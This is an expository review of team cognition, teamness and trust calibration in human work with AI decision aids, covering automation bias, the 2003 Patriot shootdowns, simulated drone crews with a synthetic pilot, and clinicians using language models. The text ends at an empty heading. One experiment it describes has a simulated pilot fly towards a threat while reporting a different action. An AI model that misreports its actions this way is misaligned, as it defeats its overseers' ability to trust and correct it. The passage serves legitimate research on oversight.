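# Team Cognition, Teamness and Trust in Human Work with AI Decision Aids

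## Decision aids, teams and trust: the background

Team cognition is the perceiving, knowing, planning and deciding that a team does as a unit. The study of teams goes back to field research on military crews in the 1950s, according to the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a review for the Air Force. Since about 2023 some researchers have applied concepts from team research to one person working with one AI decision aid. An AI decision aid, also called an AI decision-support system, uses AI to inform, recommend or propose a decision that a person is responsible for. Examples include hospital software that flags a patient as probably developing sepsis and a program that compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph.

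Human-AI teaming is a young and scattered field. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) found 104 peer-reviewed empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. Performance was the most common subject, followed by trust, and since 2020 research has moved from controlled demonstrations towards higher-stakes settings. Many of the studies concern games, aviation and emergency response, though, and their findings may not hold for someone who reads a recommendation off a screen.

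### From presenting information to acting on it

According to *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023), decision aids from the 1970s to the 1990s mostly collected and presented information, for jobs such as assigning military housing or planning how many officers a service would need. In the 2000s, designers turned to aids that recommended a decision. Machine learning has since produced aids that handle far more complex information, and some that can also carry out the decision.

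How much an aid takes over affects what its user can learn about it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that supplies much of the field's vocabulary, uses an existing division of automation into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out an action. Someone whose display highlights possible targets can also look at the raw picture, and so can check the highlighting without relying on it. But an operator can judge an automatic pump controller only while it runs the pump. An operator who has gone back to manual control can no longer see how the controller performs, which may be one reason trust does not fully recover once a faulty controller improves.

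Airport face matching is a clear example of a decision aid that makes recommendations. The system compares the traveller with the identity document and displays "match" or "mismatch", and a security officer then approves or overrides the result. Face-matching algorithms are already more accurate than people in many circumstances, as Cohen and colleagues point out, so the officer has to correct a system that may well perform better than they do. An override can stop an impostor whom the system passed, but it can also delay an honest traveller whom the system identified correctly.

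### Supervisory control and how it fails

Cohen and colleagues describe the officer's position as supervisory control, in which a person checks an automated system and may veto what it does. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, defines the term more narrowly in *Patriot Wars*. For Hawley, a supervisor is "on the loop", meaning that the system runs by itself while the person sets goals, watches and steps in when necessary. A person who still makes most of the decisions is "in the loop". By that standard, an officer who must approve every result is formally in the loop, but differs little from one on the loop if approval becomes a reflex.

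There are decent reasons to keep a person involved. Many laws and ethical codes require it. The European Union's draft AI Act, for example, required human oversight of high-risk systems, although critics said it did not specify how oversight would make decisions safer or how to measure it. People can also improvise. After geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the pilots landed by hand on the Hudson River and everyone aboard survived.

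People often check an aid's recommendations badly. Automation bias is the tendency to adopt an automated recommendation even when the available evidence shows that it is wrong. Complacency is the tendency to stop looking closely because the aid is usually right, and so to miss its errors. An officer who notices that the two faces differ but approves the match anyway shows automation bias, while one who has stopped comparing the faces is complacent.

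Either way, the officer's check is no longer independent. The National Academies committee cites studies in which correct recommendations improved people's decisions, but incorrect ones made people more likely to make the same error. Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly passes one impostor in 100, and an officer comparing faces unaided would miss one in five. If their errors were unrelated, the officer would catch four out of five of the system's mistakes, and only one impostor in 500 would get past both. If the officer simply follows the display, one in 100 would still get through.

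Workload explains part of this. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had several tasks besides watching a reliable automated system often missed its failures, while people with nothing else to do caught almost all of them. The lapses persisted in repeat experiments with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Doing the job by hand for ten minutes substantially improved later detection. A trusting temperament seems to explain less. In one experiment, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected more of the failures (53.4%) than people who scored low (18.7%). Because monitoring takes effort, it can be sensible to check a system less often if it seldom fails, even though some errors will then get through.

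People also reject good advice. Lee and See use "misuse" for inappropriate reliance on automation and "disuse" for rejecting what it can do, as when paper-mill operators refused to use automated controllers. People who initially assume an aid is perfect may abandon it when they find that it is not, and they are more likely to reject an automated aid than a human one even when they report preferring the automated one. An officer who has once detained the wrong person after relying on the system might start overriding its correct results.

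### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Patriot identified targets by programmed criteria, so it was an older kind of automation than today's AI, but its crews had a supervisory role.

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003 (23 March local time). According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the missile crew's radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically but received no answer, most likely because of a power failure in the Tornado's equipment. The missile crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained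 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they launched a missile, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator. If the missile crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the target as its flight path changed.

Commanders then wanted a chance to check before any further launch, so they had batteries keep their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. The director meant only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order started an engagement. With no ballistic missile to find, the interceptor picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

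Some papers misdate these events. Cohen and colleagues put them in 2004, but they happened in March and April 2003, as contemporary coverage such as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports. Cohen and colleagues also describe personnel who failed to veto automated engagements, which fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado. The Tornado's attackers accepted a wrong classification and fired the missile themselves, so a rule that a human must approve each launch would not have saved it.

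Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, applies the term "automation bias" to the crews and notes that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units hit friendly aircraft. Hawley also warns against blaming the crews too much, because operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified targets, but operator training did not reflect this. The British board of inquiry named eight contributory factors in the Tornado's loss, including classification criteria far too broad for the Iraqi threat and a battery whose communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that there were nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. A largely automatic protocol designed for heavy missile attack was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.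 The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

Giving operators more control does not by itself make them good at using it. Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army's study of the human side of the shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley came to doubt that anyone can do that job reliably. This is the judgement of one specialist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, based on two accidents and the wider research on automation, but the monitoring experiments support it.

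### What makes a team

The National Academies committee, following Eduardo Salas and colleagues, defines a team as two or more individuals with common goals, assigned roles and interdependence. Interdependence means that each party needs something from the other to do its part of the work. The committee does not require every member to be human, and points out that soldiers have long worked with animals. An officer and a face matcher are less obviously a team. Their roles are distinct enough, but the system can produce its result without the officer's help, and its only goals are the ones its designers built in.

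Researchers disagree about where a team's cognition is. Some locate it in what the members know. Each member has a mental model, an organised understanding of the current situation and where it is heading. When these models overlap or fit together, the team has a shared mental model, and members can anticipate what the others will do and need without having to ask. Researchers who take this view study a team by finding out what each member knows and comparing the results. At the checkpoint, they would naturally ask whether the officer knows which photographs the system handles poorly. It is harder to say what the system's half of a shared model would be.

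The other answer, interactive team cognition, locates team cognition in the interactions between members. Two crews with identical knowledge can respond quite differently to an unexpected event because in one of them the right person speaks up in time. Researchers who take this view study the interactions themselves, such as whether a "mismatch" changes where the officer looks or whether the officer's doubt leads to a second photograph. Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to decision aids and argue that a person and an AI can show team-level cognition to varying degrees, a property they call teamness.

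### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of following or using the aid's output. They argue that beliefs about the aid shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely, but that intention may not become action. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because they have even less confidence in their own skill.

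Hospital rules can make nurses rely on an alert they don't trust. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal story of June 2023, describes an alert telling Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, that a patient had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because it took no account of the patient's leukaemia, but hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override. Counting only how often nurses followed alerts would mistake compliance under such rules for trust. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart who refused to give intravenous fluids when told to do so after an AI sepsis alert, because the patient was on dialysis and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs.

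Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in an aid and what the aid can do in the case at hand. Trust that exceeds the aid's capability is overtrust and tends to produce misuse; trust that falls short is distrust and tends to produce disuse. An officer might judge a face matcher's average accuracy correctly and still have poorly calibrated trust, relying on it equally for a sharp recent photograph and a blurred one from nine years ago. Lee and See would say that this officer's trust lacks specificity, because it does not change with the system's capability from one situation to the next.

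Trust in an aid also differs from trust between colleagues, which is mutual. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but was actually the same controller. People's willingness to delegate depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they appeared, but only when they believed they were dealing with a human. This may be because people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

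That might be a reason to apply the idea of a team only to people. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, would prefer designers to say "supertools", because "teammate" raises expectations that an AI system cannot meet. The National Academies committee disagrees and sees value in treating the person and the AI as a team, generally with the person in authority, because this draws attention to communication and coordination. Even so, it expects the team to have no advantage over either working alone unless people can predict the AI, trust it appropriately, decide accurately with its input and control it in time. If an officer and a face matcher worked more like a team, or the officer only felt that they did, they would not necessarily let fewer impostors through. If checking by a lone supervisor often fails, does it help to understand the person and the AI as a team, or to design them as one?

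## Team cognition as interaction

Whether it helps to treat an officer and a face matcher as a team depends partly on where one looks for a team's thinking. In *Interactive team cognition*, Cooke, Gorman and colleagues (2013) look for it in what the members do together. They argue that team cognition is an activity rather than a property or product, that researchers should measure it at the team level, and that it is inseparable from its context.

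In *Team Cognition as Interaction*, Cooke (2015) describes the traditional approach to team cognition as starting from individual knowledge. Testing each member of a drone crew would show whether the navigator knows the altitude limit at a target, but not whether the navigator mentions it before the aircraft gets there.

Knowledge still matters in the theory. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, a 2016 report to the US Office of Naval Research, Cooke, Demir and McNeese describe interactions as "more directly tied to team effectiveness than knowledge". This is a claim about relative importance, so experiments can test it.

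### Evidence from simulated drone crews

Most of the evidence comes from a laboratory in Mesa, Arizona, where crews of three fly a simulated drone and photograph ground targets. The navigator plans the route and knows the restrictions at each waypoint, the pilot controls the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera. For each target, the navigator must give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer must agree on an altitude and airspeed, and the photographer must report whether the picture is good enough to move on. Crews start each 40-minute mission with 1,000 points and lose some for missed targets, slow photography and time spent with a warning or alarm showing.

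Cooke's conference talk *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) summarises the early findings. Crews' scores typically rose over the first four missions and then levelled off. Their communication also improved and became more standardised. Their knowledge changed mainly during the first mission, so it cannot easily explain the later gains. But everyone had to reach a set standard in training before the first mission, which left little for them to learn. The result suggests that interaction matters once people know their jobs, but it does not show that knowing the job matters less.

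In another experiment, 39 crews returned after a break of either three to five weeks or 10 to 13 weeks. About half kept the same members, and the rest were mixed into new combinations. Only the unchanged crews with the short break avoided a drop in performance. Yet the mixed crews improved on experimenters' ratings of how well they passed information to one another, while the unchanged crews did not. Cooke counts this as support for the theory because interaction changed while knowledge stayed the same in either group.

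This support is awkward, though, because the mixed crews interacted better but scored worse. *Changes in team composition after a break* (Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, 2006) describes the loss of performance as short-lived and suggests that new partners broke up fixed habits, leaving crews more adaptable. *Team coordination dynamics* (Gorman, Amazeen and Cooke, 2010) tested adaptability with "roadblocks", unexpected changes such as a new target. Mixed crews coordinated more stably than unchanged ones, and crews with more stable coordination overcame more roadblocks.

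*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) reports an experiment with 26 crews that comes closest to directly comparing the effects of shared knowledge and interaction. Some crews had cross-training, which aims to build shared knowledge. Others had perturbation training, in which trainers restricted the crew's usual interactions so that its members had to find new ways to coordinate. A third group practised standard procedures. Three of the nine missions tested how crews handled novel situations. Perturbation-trained crews did significantly better than the others in two of these tests, and cross-trained crews had the highest average score in the third. Cross-trained crews also gained the most shared knowledge about teamwork, while procedural training produced the least adaptable crews. Overall, practice at interacting had a modest advantage over training that built shared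 knowledge.

### A synthetic pilot joins the crew

Before replacing the human pilot with software, Cooke and colleagues tested the effect of people's expectations alone. They ran 20 crews, each with a human volunteer as the pilot, out of sight of the other two members. They told the navigator and photographer in half the crews that the pilot was a computer, and in the other half that the pilot was a person at another site.

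The two groups' scores were almost identical. People who were told the pilot was synthetic rated it more highly as a team member and reported less workload by the last mission. Their crews also exchanged more suggestions (696 against 511). Cooke and colleagues interpret this as a need to control the automation, but the difference was statistically weak. The deception may not have worked well. When asked afterwards, 90% of the navigators and photographers with a supposedly synthetic pilot said they had suspected the pilot was human, although the question was somewhat leading.

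A later account of the same experiment, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019), is less favourable to the "synthetic" crews. It reports that they planned less, took good photographs less efficiently and communicated more predictably, whereas the 2016 report found no significant difference in predictability. It is therefore unclear how much the belief alone changes how people interact.

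*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also reports the main experiment, which had 30 crews, ten for each kind of pilot. In the first group the pilot was a program that the Air Force Research Laboratory had built with ACT-R, an established framework for simulating human memory, vision and action. The program had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, but it struggled with the varied ways people write, so the experimenters gave its crewmates message templates. In the control group the pilot was a volunteer as inexperienced as the other two crew members. In the third group an experimenter played an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Each crew flew five missions.

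| Pilot | Crew's score | Pilot's own score | Efficiency at targets | Status updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 293 | 608 | 820 | 14.9 |
| Inexperienced volunteer | 249 | 765 | 866 | 19.3 |
| Expert with a script | 398 | 854 | 939 | 25.5 |

The crews with the expert did best on every measure. Overall scores did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the synthetic and control crews, but the synthetic crews were slower or less accurate at their targets, and their scores fell between the first mission and the last. The software stopped responding in four missions, so the researchers estimated those scores statistically.

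Cooke and colleagues looked for an explanation in how the crews "pushed" information (volunteered what a crewmate would need) and "pulled" it (asked for it). As crews gain experience, they usually push more and pull less. In the control crews, questions about other members' status fell from 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth, while in the synthetic crews they barely changed (5.5 and 5.8). The synthetic crews also gave fewer status updates and tended to repeat requests more often.

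Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic crews pulled information more than they pushed it, though Demir and colleagues report that the all-human crews did more of both. A message log in Cooke's talk shows a failure to push. The synthetic pilot requested the next waypoint and got the navigator's answer 56 seconds later, and its next request of this kind took 140 seconds to answer. A navigator who anticipated the pilot's needs would have sent both waypoints unprompted.

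The pilot scores are perhaps the best argument here for measuring at the level of the team. In 120 test runs with simple simulated crewmates, the synthetic pilot averaged 889, better than the human novices. With real people in the other two seats, it averaged 608. Part of this gap must come from the breakdowns, since the synthetic pilot's scores varied far more than the human pilots'. Even so, testing the software alone would have given a badly misleading forecast of its performance in a crew.

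The expert's crews show the opposite effect. Demir and colleagues call one member's influence on how the others communicate "entrainment" and consider it one of their most important findings. But the expert had an advantage at both flying and communicating, so the experiment does not establish how much of the crews' success came from well-timed messages.

### Later experiments

Applications of the theory to AI build on these studies, which tested crews mostly under routine conditions. A third experiment added failures. An experimenter hidden from the crew imitated the synthetic pilot, including its limited vocabulary, and made it fail at planned moments. Twenty crews flew ten missions in two sessions. Sometimes a display lost information, and sometimes the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot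 fly towards a known threat while reporting that it was doing something else.

Cooke reports that the crews overcame 65% of the display failures, 64% of the pilot's failures and 41% of the attacks. Over the missions, they got better at handling display failures but worse at handling the pilot's failures, and their trust in the pilot declined. Trust in the pilot was lowest in the crews that performed worst, which also trusted their human colleagues less than the best crews did. Low trust may therefore have been as much a result of poor performance as a cause of it.

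*Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (Bhatti, Demir and colleagues, 2021) examined how trust relates to volunteering information, but a person was still playing the AI. The drone experiments' evidence about real software therefore comes largely from one ACT-R program that predates today's language models. A current model would hardly need message templates, which removes one source of trouble, but fluent language does not guarantee that it will volunteer what a teammate is about to need. Demir and colleagues attribute the synthetic pilot's poor coordination to a design that covered its own task and very little of anyone else's.

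Researchers have also become more careful about what counts as evidence of team cognition. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) does not accept frequent communication as sufficient. A message counts only if it carries content relevant to the task, another party takes it up, and it contributes to a change in the team's understanding, plans or coordination. The drone experiment on expectations supports this caution, since crews that sent more messages tended to score lower.

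### Turning messages into measures

To measure interaction, researchers first record who sends each message, to whom and when. In the drone task they can then calculate a coordination score for each target from three times: when the navigator gives the information (I), when the pilot and photographer negotiate (N), and when the photographer gives feedback on the picture (F).

κ = (F − I) / (F − N)

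If the information comes at 100 seconds, the negotiation at 160 and the feedback at 190, the score is 90/30, or 3. If the crew negotiates at 100 seconds and gets the information at 160, with the feedback still at 190, the score is 30/90, or about 0.33. A score below 1 means the crew negotiated before it had the information. Researchers follow the score from target to target to see how steady the crew's coordination is.

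Recurrence analysis identifies moments at which a crew returns to an earlier state, and it needs no model of the task. For example, members A, B and C might send six messages in the order A B C A B C. Pairing each message with every later one gives 15 pairs. The sender is the same in three of them (the first and fourth messages, the second and fifth, and the third and sixth), so the recurrence rate is 3/15, or 20%.

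Determinism is the share of these matches that belong to a repeated sequence. Here all three do, because A B C happens twice in the same order, so determinism is 100%. On a plot with time along both axes, the matches form a diagonal line. With the order A B C B A C, each person still sends two messages and there are still three matches, but none of them line up. The recurrence rate is still 20%, and determinism is zero. In general,

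determinism = Σ l·P(l) for lines of at least the minimum length / Σ l·P(l) for lines of every length

where P(l) is the number of diagonal lines of length l and an isolated match counts as a line of length 1. The example uses a minimum length of 2.

For real crews, Demir and colleagues divided each mission into minutes and gave each member a 1 for every minute in which they sent a message and a 0 otherwise. They counted a match only when all three members' series repeated at the same time, which is called joint recurrence. This coding ignores what the messages were about. It also treats shared silence as a repeated state, so silence can count as "predictable communication". In the synthetic crew they plot, high determinism tended to coincide with minutes when nobody wrote anything.

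Entropy measures variety. If p is the share of the time that each kind of event takes up, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

in bits. Entropy is zero if only one kind of event happens and two bits if four kinds are equally common. Cooke and her colleagues give every combination of sender and recipient its own code, second by second, and calculate entropy in a window that moves along the mission. A peak after a failure indicates that the crew is reorganising. Crews that overcame display failures tended to take a long time to reach the peak in their communication, whereas crews that overcame the pilot's failures tended to reorganise their use of the controls quickly. Neither fast nor slow reorganisation is better in itself.

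### Neither rigid nor erratic

These measures led to the claim that teams do best when their coordination is neither rigid nor erratic. *Team coordination and effectiveness in human autonomy teaming* (2019) reports that crews performed best when they were "metastable", meaning that they settled into patterns but could leave them when circumstances changed. Demir and colleagues illustrate this with one crew of each kind from the main experiment. The synthetic crew, which they describe as rigid, had a determinism of 52%, compared with 47% for the crew with the expert pilot and 34% for the unstable control crew.

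The idea is plausible, since a crew that always follows the same routine will struggle with a surprise and a crew without a routine will waste time on ordinary targets. But the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The crews with moderate stability were the ones with an expert pilot, so expertise could have produced both the stability and the good scores. Moderate stability also has no fixed value. In the experiment on expectations, Demir and colleagues cite a control crew with 46% determinism as an example of less predictable communication, yet they call 47% metastable in the next experiment. In the third experiment, they describe a successful crew with 48% as more rigid than an unsuccessful one with 54%, although higher determinism on their measure means more rigid communication.

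Different measures of stability also give different results. In the main experiment, Cooke also reports the Lyapunov exponent, which estimates whether small differences in coordination fade or grow. By this measure, the synthetic crews differed from the rest, but the expert's crews were no more stable than the control crews. The communication medium can also affect measured stability. When Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews using text with ten using voice, the text crews coordinated more stably, but the two groups' performance scores did not differ significantly. A stability score is hard to interpret without knowing what the task and equipment require.

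### The accept-or-reject screen

The equipment matters even more for a decision aid. In an invented example, a face matcher displays a result for each of 20 travellers, and an officer presses "accept" or "reject" each time. The log alternates between system and officer throughout. After the system displays a result, the probability that the officer acts next is 1, so the entropy of who acts next is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. After the officer presses a button, the system always acts next, so the entropy is again zero, and determinism is 100%.

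An officer who examines every face and one who presses "accept" without looking both get exactly these values, because the designer fixed the turn order. The values therefore contain no information about how the officer uses the system, though in a drone crew they might indicate extreme rigidity.

A researcher would have to record what happens inside each turn, and the interface would have to allow something to happen there. These events would be more useful:

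| Event | Example at the checkpoint | What to record with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request for evidence | The officer asks for a second photograph or the system's similarity score | What prompted the request, and whether an answer came |
| Challenge | The officer marks a "match" as doubtful and gives a reason | Whether the system or a colleague responded to the reason |
| Officer's revision | The officer changes an initial judgement after seeing the evidence | Whether the new judgement was correct |
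| System's revision | A new photograph changes "match" to "mismatch" | Whether the new result was correct |

Suppose one officer accepts all 20 results immediately. Coding the officer's first response to each result gives an entropy of zero. A second officer accepts 12 immediately, requests evidence for six and challenges two, which gives 1.30 bits. The measure now distinguishes the two officers, but it does not show whether the second is checking well. If eight of the photographs are old or blurred, and the second officer's requests and challenges all concern those eight, the officer is probably doing something useful. A third officer who makes the same number of requests and challenges at random would also score 1.30 bits.

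Entropy therefore must be paired with a record of what prompted each event and what resulted, much as Josten requires. None of this can happen on a screen with only two buttons. The officer may still study the two faces, but that is one person's thinking, and the theory does little to explain it.

### From a drone crew to one recommendation

In principle, two parties are enough for a team. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 133 studies, includes pairs of one person and one AI agent. But it excludes studies in which people merely use an AI-supported tool, and many decision aids are tools of this kind.

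The drone task makes communication unavoidable. No member has all the information needed for a photograph, and a message that arrives after the aircraft has passed the target is useless. Crews do better when they pass information well because passing information is a large part of the job. At the checkpoint, an officer who is good at comparing faces can reach the right answer without exchanging anything with the face matcher beyond its result. Individual skill could well matter more there than in the drone laboratory.

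Time pressure differs too. Like the drone crews, the Patriot crews of 2003 had several people, specialised roles and very little time. The F/A-18 shootdown was partly a failure of coordination between the tactical director, the crews and the system's automatic mode. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert may have longer to think, and the most important exchange may be with a doctor. The theory's third claim, that team cognition is inseparable from its context, is a reason to test findings from one of these settings before applying them to another. The participants in the synthetic-pilot experiments were also mostly students who worked together for a day or two, whereas an officer may use the same system for years.

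A fair test would keep the officers and the face-matching algorithm the same and change only what they can exchange. One group would get the two-button screen, while a second could request another photograph, mark a result as doubtful and have the system compare the faces again. A third group would receive the extra photograph automatically, since more evidence might help without any interaction. If interaction itself improves performance, officers who choose when to ask should make fewer errors with the system than those who get the same evidence automatically, even though neither the officers nor the algorithm are any better at matching faces alone.

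## Teamness, and when people feel they are in a team with an aid

Teamness is the degree to which an interaction shows team-level cognition. It can differ between teams and rise and fall within one team. Nancy Cooke and several colleagues introduced the term in an article published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, because definitions of a team that a pair either meets or fails cannot capture differences of degree. For example, an officer who can question a face matcher's result seems more like its partner than one who can only accept or reject it.

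Cooke and her colleagues illustrate the idea with three groups of dancers. Members of a folk-dance troupe dance in choreographed pairs, so each dancer's steps depend on a partner. Line dancers perform simple steps together, but each could do the steps alone. People scattered around a club are only dancing to the same music. The troupe is more of a team than the line dancers, and the clubbers become something like a team when they start a line dance, even though the group has the same members as before.

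On this view, team cognition arises when the members work interdependently and stops when they go back to working separately. An officer and a face matcher might show some teamness while checking one doubtful passport and none during the next 50 travellers' checks.

Cooke and her colleagues suggest five dimensions along which teams could vary:

| Candidate dimension | Example | The officer and the face matcher |
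| --- | --- | --- |
| Composition | A narcotics dog does work that its handler cannot do | A person and a program |
| Role differences | In "centaur" chess, a person and a program work on the same move | Both compare the same two faces |
| Shared goals and identity | A search dog and its handler probably understand the goal differently | The officer wants to stop impostors, while the program only compares images |
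| Authority | A surgical team's hierarchy can dissolve during a difficult operation and return later | The officer always has the final word |
| Interdependence | Members of a rescue team alternate between working alone and coordinating | The officer uses the program's result, but the program needs nothing from the officer |

These are only candidates, and nobody has settled how to score or combine them. For some, it is unclear whether they raise or lower teamness. Different roles make people need each other, which should raise teamness, yet centaur chess players seem closely joined because they share a single role. Interdependence stands apart from the other candidates because Cooke and her colleagues consider it necessary for team cognition to arise at all. A conference panel, *Future of Team Research* (2024), adopted teamness as a guiding idea, reasoning that researchers no longer have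 a definitive answer to who or what a team is.

### Can the decision be split in two?

Cohen and colleagues apply teamness to decision aids. In their account, a person and an AI have teamness to the extent that their interaction produces a result that cannot be divided into the person's contribution and the AI's. The two do not need separate roles. One of their examples is a 2005 chess contest in which amateurs working with computers beat both grandmasters and computers. Cohen and colleagues think the way the amateurs and computers worked together may explain the victory. The victory alone does not establish this, because the amateurs may simply have been good at choosing which of the computer's moves to play.

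The proposal does not include a way to measure teamness. One option is to test whether an observer could predict the joint decision from the answers that the person and the aid gave separately. In an invented example, three officers each check 100 travellers. They judge each pair of faces without help, then see the system's result and make a final decision. Each officer agrees with the system on 80 travellers and keeps that answer. In ten of the other 20 cases, only the officer finds a match, and in the remaining ten, only the system does.

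| Officer's habit | What happens in the 20 disagreements | Decisions predictable from the two separate answers | Decisions predictable with a record of the exchange as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defers | The officer always follows the system | 100 | 100 |
| Asks | The officer has the system compare a new photograph and follows the new result, which supports the officer in half of each kind of disagreement | 90 | 100 |
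| Guesses | The officer picks a side at random | About 90 | About 90 |

Unpredictability is not enough by itself, since the officer who guesses is as unpredictable as the one who asks. What matters is how much of it the exchange explains. If S is the officer's solo answer, A the aid's output, J the joint decision and E the record of the exchange, then

T = H(J | S, A) − H(J | S, A, E)

where H(J | S, A) is the average uncertainty about the decision, in bits, for someone who knows both separate answers. The officer who asks leaves one bit of uncertainty in 20% of cases, or 0.2 bits on average, and the record of the exchange removes all of it, so T is 0.2. For the officer who guesses, T is 0.2 − 0.2, or zero. It is also zero for the officer who defers, because there was no uncertainty to begin with.

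This test would be awkward to run. People who judge the same faces twice do not always give the same answer, so a researcher who collected the officer's solo answers on another day would have to allow for this inconsistency. Collecting them just before the system's result appears avoids that problem but changes the job, because people may defend an answer they have already given. The phrase "cannot be divided" is also too strong. The log for the officer who asks records who requested the photograph and which program compared it, so in one sense every step can be attributed. The phrase has to mean only that the two starting answers do not determine the outcome.

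A high T does not mean that the decisions are good. If the system is nearly always right, the officer who defers to it will probably make the fewest errors, even though there is no teamness.

### Buttons and conversations

When there are only two possible answers, the joint decision can hardly be new. If the officer and the system disagree, the decision has to match one of them, so their interaction can affect only which answer is chosen. But a doctor who plans a treatment with a language model could end up with one that neither would have produced alone. Conversational aids therefore allow for much more teamness.

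People do not necessarily take that opportunity. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, observed 12 US clinicians thinking aloud as they worked through two complex cases with the help of language models. Both cases were transplant patients with serious infections. In 86% of encounters they used the model to look up facts, such as guidelines or doses. In 70% they scanned the answer for the part they wanted instead of reading it through.

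One clinician described a complete antibiotic plan aloud, then asked the model only how to adjust the vancomycin dose for the patient's kidneys. The model's answer also included reasons and alternative treatments, but the clinician stopped reading once the dose appeared. Their contributions to this decision are easy to separate, since the clinician supplied the plan and the model supplied the dose. Some participants deliberately asked the model only narrow questions because they did not want it to direct the reasoning.

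These percentages are rough. Five AI coders classified each encounter before a researcher decided the final label. The AI coders' agreement on how clinicians read the answers was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, their majority label matched the researcher's own coding 96% of the time, and the clinicians' remarks are consistent with the percentages. One clinician described skipping most of the answer and looking only for confirmation that the plan was acceptable.

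Seven of the 12 clinicians could use the model however they liked. The other five, in a later phase, first had to write a note to a specialist that summarised the case and asked a question, and then give it to the model. These five engaged with the answers more critically. They checked whether the model had picked up the main problem, and one complained that it listed a "hemodynamic assessment" as a step when it should have recommended giving oxygen.

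This looks closer to teamness, but the five were different people following different instructions, so it is hard to tell whether the specialist's role, the longer prompt or the clinicians themselves explain the difference. Also, an objection made aloud to a researcher cannot change the model's answer. To meet Josten's criterion, the clinician would have to type the objection in and the model would have to use it.

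Rahdari and colleagues also asked about voice and on-screen displays. Nobody used voice in the study, but clinicians who discussed it doubted that spoken answers would suit decisions, because a listener cannot skim them or glance back. Clinicians preferred those of the 14 mock-up displays that showed all the relevant factors at once, such as scores or side-by-side cards. They disliked having to zoom in or open layers, and they found probabilities of little use, with one not knowing what to do with "a 63% confidence".

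The displays they liked best therefore needed little interaction. A diagram showing why the software ruled out a drug may well improve a doctor's reasoning without raising teamness. A busy doctor may prefer that, so designers who aim for more teamness cannot assume that users want it.

### Perceiving a team, a teammate or a person

Teamness is a property of an interaction, so researchers look for it in what the person and the aid do. The person's feelings about the aid are separate from teamness and have at least three parts. Perceived teamness is how much the person feels that the two are working as a team. Teammate-likeness is how much the person sees the aid as a teammate rather than a tool. Human-likeness is how much the person attributes human traits to the aid.

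One of these can be present without another. A doctor might develop a plan over several rounds with a language model and still think of the model as a search engine, which would be teamness without much perception of it. Someone can regard a colleague as a teammate but feel that the two of them did not work as a team that day. A dog handler may see the dog as a teammate without mistaking it for a person.

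Politeness is not a reliable sign of any of them. People who say "please" to a computer, avoid criticising it or call it "she" still describe it as an object when asked afterwards. Cohen and colleagues use the term "ethopoeia" for treating a machine socially without believing it is human. They argue that this behaviour does not by itself lead people to see a machine as a teammate, though the two probably occur together. They also think people who object to the word "teammate" often confuse an individual's perceptions with what happens in the interaction.

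Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing the feeling of teamwork from how similar teammates' knowledge is. *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* found that participants' beliefs about whether a teammate was artificial affected how much team cognition they perceived, but had no significant effect on how similar the teammates' mental models were. A questionnaire about the feeling of teamwork could therefore show a change when a comparison of the teammates' knowledge does not.

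### The proposed feedback loop

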